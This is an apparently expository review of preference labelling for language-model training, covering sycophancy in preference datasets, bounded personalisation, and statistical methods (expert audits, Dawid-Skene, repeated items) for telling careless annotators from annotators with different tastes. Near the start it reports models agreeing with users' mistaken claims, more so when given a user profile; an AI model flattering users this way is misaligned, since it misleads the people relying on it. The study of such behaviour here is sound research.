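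Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the same tendency in three sets of human preference labels. They count agreement with a user as a fault only where the user's claim calls for correction. In Anthropic's data, the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to study differences in values. The gap was often largest where the user was right. But on mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues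 suspect that the annotators' role partly explains the difference, since a visitor to Chatbot Arena may just pick a favourite, while Community Alignment may prompt people to think about values. The datasets also contain different people and prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the role.

Ben's label is hard to use because he answers two questions with one click: which reply is true and which is pleasant. *Three Models* recommends that developers separate such questions and collect labels for each in its own way. Developers can then use Ben's choice to teach his assistant to be warm when it corrects him, but they shouldn't use it to teach the assistant anything about hot water.

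### Harmful preferences and the limits of personalisation

Suppose a user asks for a joke about a colleague and picks the reply that relies on a racial slur. If the user meant to pick it, the label correctly records their preference, but the developer still has good reason not to act on it. Whether a label is accurate and whether to act on it are separate questions. The comparisons that Meta dropped from its safety data, for example, probably included accurate labels as well as mistakes.

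In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue for letting users shape their assistants, subject to limits. They argue that RLHF already personalises models, but to the tastes of a small group of contractors, usually fewer than a hundred, who follow a company's instructions, rather than to the tastes of users. Deliberate personalisation could serve users whose dialect, values or needs differ from those of the contractors, and give people more control over a tool they rely on. They also warn that an assistant that adapts to its user may confirm the user's prejudices, encourage dependence or infer the user's identity from small amounts of data, and that millions of such assistants might leave a society with less common ground.

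Their example of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable personalisation is that a user might reasonably have a rude or sarcastic model but not a racist or extremist one. They propose three tiers of control:

- The company that provides the model must block what is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence.
- That company, or a business that builds a product on the model, may add restrictions and requirements of its own, for example that answers on contentious topics present several viewpoints.
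- The user decides the rest.

Rules in a lower tier cannot override rules in a higher one. Users might get complete freedom over tone and style, where the risks to others are small.

This specifies who decides but gives much less guidance on what they should decide. Kirk and colleagues leave open which principles determine a restriction's tier, and they note that anyone with enough skill and computing power can personalise an openly released model without asking its maker. Their later version of the argument, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), draws on political philosophy, including John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. That principle covers the racist joke but not Ben's hot water, which harms only his shirt. In the 2024 version, Kirk and colleagues also concede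 that an assistant fitted to someone's choices need not give that person what they would endorse on reflection. Limits that protect other people therefore don't settle whether to satisfy a preference that the person holding it would reject on reflection.

### Judging on someone else's behalf

Paid annotators often judge replies to prompts they did not write. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Anthropic's annotators chose the more helpful reply as if the request had been their own. Other projects ask annotators to infer what the prompt's writer intended. In those projects, a correct label reflects the writer's preference, so an annotator who accurately reports their own preference can still give a wrong label.

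If Ben labels replies for Ana, who prefers brief ones, he should pick the brief ones. He might forget and pick what he likes himself, which more care would prevent. He might also try to judge for Ana and still guess wrong, because he has seen only a question about a shirt, and more care would not fix that. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, acknowledges that an annotator who sees only the prompt may misjudge what the user wanted.

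In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a review of 95 papers, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) suggest that if "good" is subjective, the question "how good is this summary?" should become "how good is this summary for individual Y?" They warn that role-playing makes matters worse when values are at stake, because an annotator may have a distorted idea of how someone else would apply their values. Annotators who know nothing about the writer will presumably judge by what a typical writer would want, or by what they want themselves. Such labels may be useful for a shared model, but they are poor evidence of any particular user's taste. If the writer is anonymous, nobody can correct the annotator's guesses the way Ana can correct Ben's.

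### Preferred and acceptable replies

Sometimes an annotator likes both replies equally. If the interface makes her choose one, either choice is correct, but the record shows a preference she doesn't have. Kirk, Bean and colleagues found that most projects don't let annotators answer that neither reply is good, so the record may also not show when an annotator dislikes both.

Guerdan and colleagues show how far this can distort the totals. Their model breaks the choices that a developer observes into three parts:

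observed choices = F × (E × θ*)

Here θ* is the share of people with each stable response set, E gives the chance of each kind of error, and F gives the chance that someone who finds several options reasonable picks each one. Suppose nobody makes errors. Of 100 people, 30 find only reply A acceptable, 20 find only reply B acceptable, and 50 find both acceptable. If those 50 choose A 80% of the time, perhaps because it comes first on the screen, A wins 70 votes to 30. If they choose A 20% of the time, it loses 40 to 60, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

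*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let participants accept all, some or none of the replies instead of making them choose one. Twenty people in Malaysia saw prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, each with three AI-written replies. They said whether each reply was acceptable and gave a short reason. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, and in 70% of the 321 judgements, the participant accepted more than one reply. On 79% of prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by two or more of the three participants, so a developer who kept only the top reply would have discarded another that also had majority support. One set of replies came top on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

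The 79% figure shows that participants were generous, but it is no evidence that they agreed about which replies deserved acceptance. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw. If each had accepted replies at random at that rate, without reading them, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. A majority is also easy to reach with only three judges per prompt. When Chua and colleagues required all three participants to accept a reply, the share of prompts with more than one such reply fell to 21.5%. However, the participants' written reasons suggest that they had read the replies they accepted.

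The finding that most judgements accepted more than one reply matters more for personalisation, because it concerns what one person will accept. A label can correctly record which reply someone prefers and still mislead a developer about which replies they would accept. Ana might choose a brief reply over a detailed one because she slightly prefers brief replies but is content with detailed ones, or because she can't stand detailed ones. Her choice is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether an assistant that gives her detail has done little wrong or has failed her.

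### The case for one shared standard

Some researchers doubt that an individual's preferences are the right target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that people's preferences change as they learn and reflect, are often incomplete because some values can't be traded against each other, and may be morally unacceptable. An assistant trained to match them could steer someone towards a choice before that person has formed a preference about it. The paper proposes holding an assistant to the norms of its role and to an ideal of what a good assistant does. On this view, the flattering reply to Ben is bad however much he likes it, because a good assistant wouldn't let him ruin his shirt.

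A shared standard also has practical advantages. Röttger and colleagues note that people can read, challenge and disagree with written guidelines. A standard that exists only in one user's clicks is much harder to challenge. *Three Models* adds that when annotators merely extend the designers' judgement, the designers remain clearly responsible for the results. There is also some evidence that personalisation makes models less honest. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile just before the question, 14 models agreed with users inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often.

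But somebody has to write the shared standard. Röttger and colleagues accept that it may disregard minority views, and *Three Models* warns of elitism and paternalism when a few designers decide for everyone. An ideal of the good assistant also leaves many choices open. It rules out lying to Ben about hot water, but it doesn't determine whether a truthful answer should be two sentences or eight steps long. A good human assistant would find out which he prefers.

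*Three Models* assigns questions of style to the designers, because no tone is objectively correct and a company has an interest in how its product speaks. But it also allows that designers' preferences can refer to other people's. A company may want each user to get the style that the user likes, and then judging Ben's label by the company's standard gives the same result as judging it by his own preference. A shared standard can therefore leave some questions to the user, which brings the two positions closer together. The argument for applying the same standard to every user is strong for facts and serious harm to other people, but weak for length and tone. The difficult questions are in between, such as how bluntly an assistant should criticise a user's own work, which one person will see as a matter of manners and another as a matter of honesty.

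## Why disagreement alone cannot separate carelessness from different taste

A developer can't directly check whether Ana's labels match her own preferences, because there is no record of those preferences. It is much easier to have an expert label some of the same items and count how often Ana and the expert choose the same reply. *How Humans Help LLMs* offers a simple model of annotators for working out how much a developer can learn from that count.

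### One agreement rate, two unknowns

In the model, an annotator considers each item with probability η and otherwise picks a reply at random. This probability, the annotator's attentiveness, is the same for every item.

A random pick matches the expert's choice half the time, whatever the expert likes. When the annotator does consider the item, the chance of a match depends on how far the two people's tastes coincide. The number c measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, so that a careful annotator matches the expert with probability (1 + c)/2. With c = 1 the two always want the same reply, with c = 0 they want the same reply half the time, and with c = −1 they never do. Adding up guesses and considered choices gives

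P(agreement) = η × (1 + c)/2 + (1 − η) × 1/2 = (1 + cη)/2

The developer observes only the agreement rate. Since c and η enter the formula only as a product, two annotators with the same product have the same rate, even if their values of c and η differ.

| Annotator | c | η | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the expert's taste, considers one item in five | 1 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Considers every item, taste overlaps only slightly | 0.2 | 1 | 60% |
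| Considers every item, taste unrelated to the expert's | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Clicks at random | any | 0 | 50% |
| Considers every item, taste mostly opposed | −0.6 | 1 | 20% |

An agreement rate of 60% could come from an annotator who ignores four items in five or from one who reads everything. With c = 0, the formula gives 50% for every value of η, so auditing more items would never reveal whether the annotator had read any of them. With c = −0.6, a random clicker scores 30 points higher than a careful annotator, and an annotator with that taste would score lower by trying harder.

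The paper does not give each annotator their own taste, so the table's person-by-person reading of c goes beyond it. The paper assumes that a share p of the population prefers the first reply, and treats a careful annotator's choice as a random draw from that population. If the expert picks the first reply with probability q, then c for that item is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), and the c in the formula is the average over items. When p and q are both 0.6, c is 0.04, so even a perfectly careful annotator would match the expert only 52% of the time. For two people with fixed preferences, c is the share of items on which they prefer the same reply minus the share on which they prefer different ones.

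The extension makes the developer's problem harder. On the population reading, c depends only on the items and the expert, so it is the same for every annotator. If c is positive, more careful annotators agree with the expert more often, and the developer can rank them correctly with a large enough audit. Once people have their own tastes, each annotator has a different c, and to learn Ana's, the developer would need to know the preferences that her labels were meant to reveal.

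The agreement rate still limits how careless someone can be. Since c lies between −1 and 1, η must be at least the distance between twice the agreement rate and 1. An annotator who agrees with the expert 90% of the time must be considering at least 80% of items. One who agrees only 20% of the time must be considering at least 60%, because nobody can avoid the expert's choices that consistently by guessing. A very low score is therefore good evidence of attention, although a screening test would reject an annotator with that score first. Scores near 50% are the least informative.

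### How many items an expert would have to check

Even on the easier population reading, checking one annotator takes a lot of work. *How Humans Help LLMs* analyzes how many items an inspector must examine to tell an annotator who considers every item from one who considers, say, 80% of them. The paper derives a lower limit on the sum of the probabilities of passing the careless annotator and failing the careful one. Bringing that limit down to a reasonable level takes roughly 100 to 500 items on three of four preference datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback) and far fewer on the fourth, Skywork.

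The difference comes from how clear the choices are. Most pairs in Skywork have an obvious winner, while most in the other three are close calls, for which careful people's labels look much like coin flips. By the paper's formula, the number of items needed rises steeply as choices get closer. If the developer wants the two error probabilities to add up to no more than 10%, the inspector needs at least 28 items when 95% of the population prefers the same reply in every pair, and at least about 1,900 when only 60% does.

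These are best-case figures, because the formula assumes the inspector knows the true share of the population that prefers each reply. In the paper's example, an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week and is checked weekly. An expert who must review several hundred of those labels might as well do the labelling, but the expert's work would then need checking too.

The range of 100 to 500 is only a rough guide to human disagreement, since the paper did not poll many people about each pair. Its preference probabilities came from reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, ratings on five qualities for HelpSteer, and scores by OpenAI's GPT-4 for UltraFeedback. Some of the apparent close calls may be pairs that the reward model scored inaccurately, but others are genuinely close. In one HelpSteer pair, both replies to a prompt about the history of the bed cover simple ancient platforms, medieval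 canopies and adjustable beds. The paper uses this pair as an example in which neither choice could be called a mistake.

The number of items needed also depends on c. The paper proves that the error in any estimate of η shrinks no faster than 1/(|c|√n), where n is the number of audited items. Auditing an annotator with c = 0.2 therefore takes about 25 times as many items as auditing one with c = 1 for the same precision. This assumes the developer knows c. If they don't, auditing more items only gives a more precise estimate of the product cη. After 10,000 items, the developer would know to within about one percentage point that an annotator agrees with the expert 60% of the time, but could not tell which of the table's two 60% annotators this was.

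### Three explanations for the same vote

Developers often have less information than this, because many datasets don't record who gave each label. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved what someone can learn from such anonymous labels when annotators must choose one of two replies. They describe each pair of replies with three quantities. The average lean, μ, is the share of votes for one reply minus the share for the other. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between people in how strongly each leans. The third, α, is the share of responses that would have been "neither" or "no preference" if the interface had allowed it.

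If 70% of labels favour a brief reply and 30% a detailed one, μ is 0.4. At least three quite different populations could have produced that vote:

| Population | Persistent disagreement (τ) | No preference (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the brief reply but clicks at random 60% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always prefer the brief reply and 30% always prefer the detailed one | 0.84 | 0 |
| 40% always prefer the brief reply and 60% don't care and toss a coin | 0.24 | 0.6 |

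Depending on the population, the developer should average out random clicks, personalise, or ask a better question or leave the matter open. Saravanan and colleagues showed that anonymous votes determine μ and nothing else. Any test that uses only these votes to tell two such populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however many votes are collected. Their experiments use only synthetic data, but this result is a proof and doesn't rely on them. The proof assumes that labels are anonymous, so a developer who knows which annotator gave which label has more information for telling the populations apart.

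### The Dawid-Skene method and its single true label

The standard way to use annotators' identities comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody has the patient's true response. Their method needs no expert. *DAiSEE* (2016), a project that used it to label video clips for viewers' boredom, confusion and engagement, sets out the procedure in four steps:

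1. Use everyone's labels to estimate the most likely correct label for each item.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with those estimates and compute an error rate.
3. Estimate the correct labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is over.

In the general version, each annotator has a separate error rate for every combination of true label and mistaken label. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) also describes a simpler "one-coin" version, in which each annotator has one accuracy for all items. An annotator with accuracy a then has a vote weight of ln(a / (1 − a)), so a person who is right half the time has no influence.

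The method works well when each item has one correct label, because a few skilled doctors can then outvote a larger number of poor ones. It goes wrong when tastes are split 70/30. Suppose ten annotators label the 100 pairs from the earlier screening example. In 60 pairs one reply is plainly better, and in the other 40 the choice depends on taste. Seven annotators, including Dan, like brief replies, and three, including Ben, like detail. Everyone except Dan reads all the pairs, and Dan again guesses on 40 of them.

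On the 40 pairs that depend on taste, the brief reply always wins the initial vote, so the method labels it correct. This gives Ben an error rate of 40%, although all 40 of those votes accurately record what he wants. Dan's error rate is about 20%. In the next round, Dan's vote has a weight of about 1.39 and Ben's about 0.41, so the careless annotator has more than three times the influence of the careful one. Further rounds don't correct this, because the reweighting strengthens the majority that produced it. If all 100 pairs depended on taste, Ben's error rate would be 100% and his weight would turn negative, so the method would count his choice of a detailed reply as evidence that the brief one was correct.

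*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested this kind of failure in a simulation with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with two possible labels. On some items, the groups held different true opinions. Annotators sometimes ignored their group's opinion and guessed, at rates that averaged up to 25%. Each item received five labels. As the share of divisive items rose, five standard methods, including majority vote and Dawid-Skene, still recovered the majority's opinions but recovered fewer and fewer of the minority's.

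Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, estimates one correct label per group instead of one per item. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used relative of Dawid-Skene. MACE's estimates were about equally poor for both groups, so ignoring differences in taste can make competence estimates less accurate even for people in the majority. They warn that a developer may mistake good annotators who systematically disagree for bad ones.

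NUTMEG assumes that each annotator's group is known and that careful members of a group always give the same label. Those assumptions are reasonable for some questions about offensive language, where people's backgrounds matter a lot, but less so for personal taste. If Ben's combination of preferences is unique to him, his group has one member, and no one else's labels can help estimate how often he makes mistakes.

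### What patterns among many annotators can reveal

A table of named labels shows which annotators agree with one another, as well as who disagrees with the majority. If Ben and two other annotators all like detail and read carefully, they will agree with one another on nearly every item, including those where they disagree with the majority. Cal, who clicks at random, will agree with each of the others about half the time. With enough shared items, a developer can use these patterns to distinguish Ben's different taste from Cal's carelessness.

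Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, used this idea to train simulated robots. They measured how each pair of annotators' labels vary together and used the main pattern in those measurements to weight the annotators. The method assumes that a majority shares one idea of good behaviour, but it can also detect a minority that consistently departs from that idea. They present this as a proof of concept, with simulated crowds of 7 to 15 users.

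This is a limited exception to the argument so far. It requires several people to label the same items, which the large preference-labelling projects mostly avoided to save money. It also detects only tastes that several annotators share. A careful person whose taste is unrelated to everyone else's has a c of about 0 with each of them, and so looks just like Cal in the data.

Careless people also often don't choose at random, although the argument so far has assumed they do. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets whose makers identified spammers, people who gave junk answers, and kept the spammers' labels. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 online workers answered 16 opinion questions, and 40 were spammers. Most spammers' answers were statistically similar to everyone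 else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so their answers were less random than those of careful people.

Fleisig and colleagues then ranked the annotators by three common measures, including MACE and average Cohen's kappa, and removed those with the lowest scores. In the opinion survey, removing annotators by any of these measures never separated spammers from others better than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, removing about 2–4% of annotators by MACE or kappa helped a little. Removing more than about 5% by any measure moved the average label further from the genuine annotators' average, often because it removed people who disagreed rather than spammers. Neither dataset contains preference labels, but annotators in both made the kind of personal judgement on which careful people differ.

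Careless annotators who follow a fixed habit make the problem worse for preference labels. An annotator who always picks the longer reply without reading either one produces the same labels as a careful annotator who always prefers detail, so even a perfect record of who agrees with whom would not distinguish them.

### What studies of disagreement have found

If neither agreement rates nor voting patterns can show why people disagreed, researchers can examine the replies they disagreed about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, each labelled by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each reply from 1 to 5. HelpSteer2's public release left out pairs with high disagreement, but the researchers put them back.

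They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different replies and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. To find out why, they studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the causes overlap.

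| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The remaining causes concern refusals. In MultiPref, 20% of diverging pairs involved two different ways of refusing a request, while HelpSteer2 had no such pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and that over 75% involve matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Length is the most common cause in both datasets, so Ana and Ben's disagreement is typical.

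But the study can't show how much of the disagreement was careless. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the model's replies, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor. The list has no category for inattentive annotators. The researchers inferred the causes from the replies and didn't ask the annotators, so if Cal had chosen at random between a long and a short reply, they would probably have attributed the disagreement to length. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The results show that most disputed pairs differed in ways people could reasonably disagree about, but not that those differences caused the disagreement.

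Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, changed the question while keeping the people and the replies the same. They took 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, each with two replies, and had two of 33 computer science graduate students judge each item. The students rated each reply separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, said which of the two was better and by how much. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

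The two students' disagreements mostly did not fall on the same items in both formats, as they should have if they came mainly from the items or from stable differences between the students. The size of the disagreement in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other, and the most disputed items overlapped by about a quarter. A student's choice between two replies matched the choice implied by their own separate ratings only 60% of the time, while two different students who compared the same replies agreed 59% of the time. In both cases "no preference" counted as a third possible answer, so chance agreement was well below 50%.

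Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on task design than on the individual items. In their view, rating and comparing may measure related but different things. Carelessness would produce much the same pattern, since a student who guesses in both tasks will disagree with a partner on different items in each. With two students per item and no separate measure of attention, the experiment can't separate these explanations. The low overlap in disagreements is still a reason not to read every disagreement as a lasting difference in taste.

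### Could most disagreement be plain noise?

Low agreement could still usually mean carelessness if differences in taste are rare in practice, and the headline figures are compatible with that. Suppose four annotators share exactly the same taste but each guesses on 23% of items. Ignoring ties and strength of preference, at least one of them will choose differently from the others on about 39% of pairs, which is the rate of diverging pairs in MultiPref.

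There is also direct evidence that individuals are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of similar prompts whose replies the same person had scored. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful content, the typical annotator did so on about a third. These figures probably overstate the noise, because a person can have good reasons to score replies to similar prompts differently, but they are too high to dismiss.

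Noise can't explain all disagreement between annotators. Random clicks don't depend on who the annotator is, but Ivey and colleagues cite research in which conservative annotators were less likely than others to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Other studies they cite link judgements of offensiveness and politeness to age, gender and region. These studies show that annotators differ systematically, but they concern social judgements rather than chatbot replies, and they don't establish what share of disagreement those differences cause.

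Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, expect subjective tasks to contain both noise, from inattention or unclear instructions, and real differences in belief and experience. They suggest running a small pilot to see whether clearer instructions resolve the disagreements. This can catch real confusion, but it can't reliably separate the two, because strict enough instructions will also suppress differences in taste. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence whose researchers pursued agreement so intently that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series.

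If nine in ten annotators with low agreement were careless, rejecting all of them would be sensible for a shared model, but a personalised model would lose the preferences of the careful tenth. The developer also can't tell from agreement rates whether the careless share is nine in ten or three in ten. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes to find out by giving annotators some items twice.

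## Checking annotators against their own earlier answers

If a developer showed the wine-stain question again next week, with the same two replies, Ana would probably choose the brief one again and Ben the detailed one. Cal, who clicks at random, would repeat the earlier choice only about half the time. *How Humans Help LLMs* uses this difference in a test it calls self-consistency monitoring. Survey designers often repeat questions for the same reason.

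### How the repeated-item check works

The developer picks some items at random from an annotator's batch and adds a second copy of each. The annotator labels the whole batch, ideally without noticing the copies. The developer then calculates how often the two labels for an item match and compares this rate with a pass mark.

In the paper's model, the match rate depends partly on the annotator's attentiveness, η. A random click produces a match half the time. Someone who considers the item will usually choose the same reply twice, but even a careful person sometimes wavers. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the probability that an annotator who considers the item still ends up guessing. Half of those guesses match by luck, so a considered item produces a match with probability 1 − δ/2. Adding up the two cases gives

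P(match) = η × (1 − δ/2) + (1 − η) × 1/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

This formula doesn't include anyone else's preferences, because both labels come from the same person. The result of an expert audit, by contrast, depends on c, the overlap between the annotator's taste and the expert's. If Ana and Ben consider every item and their preferences never change, they each have a match rate of 100%, even though they never agree with each other.

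Suppose δ is 0.1. An annotator with η = 0.95 matches on 92.75% of duplicates, and one with η = 0.8 matches on 86%. With 100 duplicates, the best pass mark is 90 matches. About 11% of the more careful annotators would miss it by chance, and about 16% of the less careful ones would reach it. These error rates are low enough for deciding whose work to look at more closely, but not for firing people. Both fall to about 6% with 200 duplicates and to under 2% with 400. Cal, who clicks at random, is much easier to catch. With only 20 duplicates and a pass mark of 15, such an annotator would pass about 2% of the time.

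The formula allows for lapses of attention on only one of the two labels, a simplification that matters in practice. If attention lapses independently on each label, the annotator considers both copies with probability η², and the match rate becomes 1/2 + η²(1 − δ)/2. For η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, that is 78.8% instead of 86%. A developer who used the original formula would then estimate η as 0.64. This would still rank annotators with the same δ correctly, but it would underestimate how attentive they all are.

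### When repeats beat an expert audit

The paper compares the two methods by how precisely they can estimate η from n items. The smallest achievable error shrinks in proportion to 1/((1 − δ)√n) for repeats and 1/(|c|√n) for an expert audit, so repeats are more precise when 1 − δ is greater than |c|. With δ = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the expert would have to check about 20 times as many items to reach the same precision.

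With δ at 0.1, the expert does better only if nearly everyone wants the same replies. Even an expert who always picks the more popular reply reaches c = 0.9 only when careful annotators pick that reply 95% of the time. Developers who train annotators to follow one detailed standard might come close to that level of agreement, but it is unlikely on questions of taste.

In the paper's simulations, repeated questions outperformed the best possible expert audit over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are close calls. But the researchers chose the values of δ and drew matches and mismatches from the formula, so the simulations didn't measure how much real people's answers vary when a question is repeated.

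### Wavering, memory and fixed habits

The match rate gives only the product η(1 − δ), not η and δ separately. An annotator with η = 0.9 and δ = 0.1 matches on 90.5% of duplicates, and so does one with η = 0.81 and δ = 0. The first considers 90% of items but sometimes can't decide, while the second considers only 81% and always decides consistently. Collecting more duplicates would not distinguish them. An expert audit similarly gives only the product cη, but wavering can lower a careful annotator's match rate no further than 50%.

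How often someone changes their answer also depends on the person and the items. Ana has strong views about length and will repeat her choice, but someone who barely cares about length may not. Anyone will look less consistent on a batch full of close calls. A developer can reduce this problem by repeating pairs on which the annotator reported a strong preference, since a careful person should rarely change their answer on those.

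Memory has the opposite effect and makes people look more consistent. If Cal recognises a pair and repeats the earlier click, the two labels will match even if the first was meaningless. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 56 papers on language technology that report how well annotators agree with themselves. In most of them, annotators saw the repeats in the same session as the originals, and 15 papers don't give enough information to work out the interval. Two of the papers tested different intervals, one comparing one week, two weeks and one month, and the other comparing intervals from a few minutes to a few days. In both, people became less consistent as the interval grew. Forgetting would explain this, but so would real changes of mind, which are more likely over a longer interval. A match rate is therefore hard to interpret without the interval.

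Fixed habits are harder to detect. Someone who always picks the first reply will score 100% on duplicates if the replies appear in the same order both times. If the developer swaps the order, that person will choose the opposite reply each time and score 0%, which no one with consistent preferences could do. This case is realistic because the spammers who stood out in the data Fleisig and colleagues examined tended to repeat the same answer.

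Swapping the order doesn't detect an annotator who always picks the longer reply without reading either. That person scores 100% for consistency, so the formula gives an η of 1 when the true value is 0. Ben, who reads both replies and likes detail, could produce the same labels. The shortcut may even be accurate, since someone who likes long replies can usually choose correctly at a glance. It fails when the longer reply contains a mistake the person would have minded.

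Paying for consistency would make such habits more attractive. *How Humans Help LLMs* suggests linking annotators' pay to their match rate, preferably in proportion to it rather than as a bonus for reaching a threshold. The paper assumes that annotators who want to save effort will guess, which lowers their match rate and pay. But always choosing the longer reply takes almost no effort and earns full pay, while a careful annotator who wavers on close calls earns less.

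An annotator who secretly passes the work to a chatbot may also look very consistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) compared one expert reader with three families of AI models. Each reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave every segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert's segment boundaries mostly stayed in place, but the labels often changed, even though the expert had devised them. The kappa between the expert's readings was only 0.17 to 0.29, while the models' kappas were 0.50 to 0.85.

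Timing explains part of the gap, because the models repeated the task almost immediately. A single expert also can't represent people in general. Still, Shvets reasonably suggests that unusually stable labels may be a sign that a machine produced them, and cites research in which 33–46% of crowd workers used language models for a writing task.

### How often people repeat their own choices

Abercrombie and colleagues measured consistency directly by having crowd workers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label the same texts again two weeks later. They accepted only workers whose previous clients had approved all their work. Thirty people began the study, and 16 finished both rounds. None of the tasks involved preference labels, although deciding whether a text is offensive does call for personal judgement.

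*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people like chatbot replies that draw on stored information about them. Participants compared pairs of replies to their own past questions, and one reply in each pair used their personal details. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a much shorter interval. Eight annotators rated how similar two AI-written replies were, and each saw three pairs again, in reverse order, after at least 12 other items.

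| Study | What people judged | Interval | Sample | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Is this text offensive? (two options) | Two weeks | 16 people, 50 texts | 74.4% |
| | Is it positive, negative or objective? | Two weeks | 16 people, 50 texts | 69.2% |
| | Does one sentence follow from another? (three options) | Two weeks | 16 people, 50 texts | 72.6% |
| | Does this expression refer to something? (two options) | Two weeks | 16 people, 50 texts | 80.5% |
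| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which reply is better? | Three days | 10 people, 75 pairs | 68.0% |
| | Pairs first judged "much better" | Three days | 46 of those pairs | 73.9% |
| | Pairs first judged "slightly better" | Three days | 29 of those pairs | 58.6% |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | How similar are two replies? (five-point scale) | At least 12 items | 8 people, 24 repeats | 67–79% |

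Across all four tasks, Abercrombie and colleagues' participants gave the same answer two weeks later 74.2% of the time and agreed with each other 66.7% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these texts, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones. But the small gap between the two rates suggests that much of the disagreement between people on disputed items isn't a lasting difference in taste, because people also change their own answers.

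No annotator in that experiment resembled Cal. Individual match rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, whereas someone clicking at random would have scored about 42% on this mix of two-option and three-option tasks. Each person's rate is based on 200 texts, so chance alone would account for roughly half of the variance between people. The check could have caught a random clicker, but it would not have ranked these 16 annotators reliably.

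Abercrombie and colleagues also proposed using both kinds of agreement to explain disagreements. If people disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labels are poor. By this rule, 14.5% of the texts were subjective and 36.5% fell into the second group. To test the rule, two researchers classified the disputed texts by hand, but their classifications weren't significantly related to the agreement figures. The two researchers often disagreed with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The test therefore didn't confirm the rule, but it is weak evidence against it.

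The similarity ratings fit the rule better. Different annotators' ratings of how close two replies were in meaning were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time. When annotators rated a pair again, they were always within one point of their first rating. We would expect this pattern if annotators consistently differed from one another, though they may have remembered their first ratings over such a short interval.

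The 68% figure for preference labels has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and participants who switched to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. The researchers deliberately chose pairs with substantial differences, so near-identical replies can't explain the result. Strong preferences were more consistent than slight ones. That could be chance in so small a sample, but one would also expect it if people mostly change their answers when the choice is close. The researchers later trained and tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

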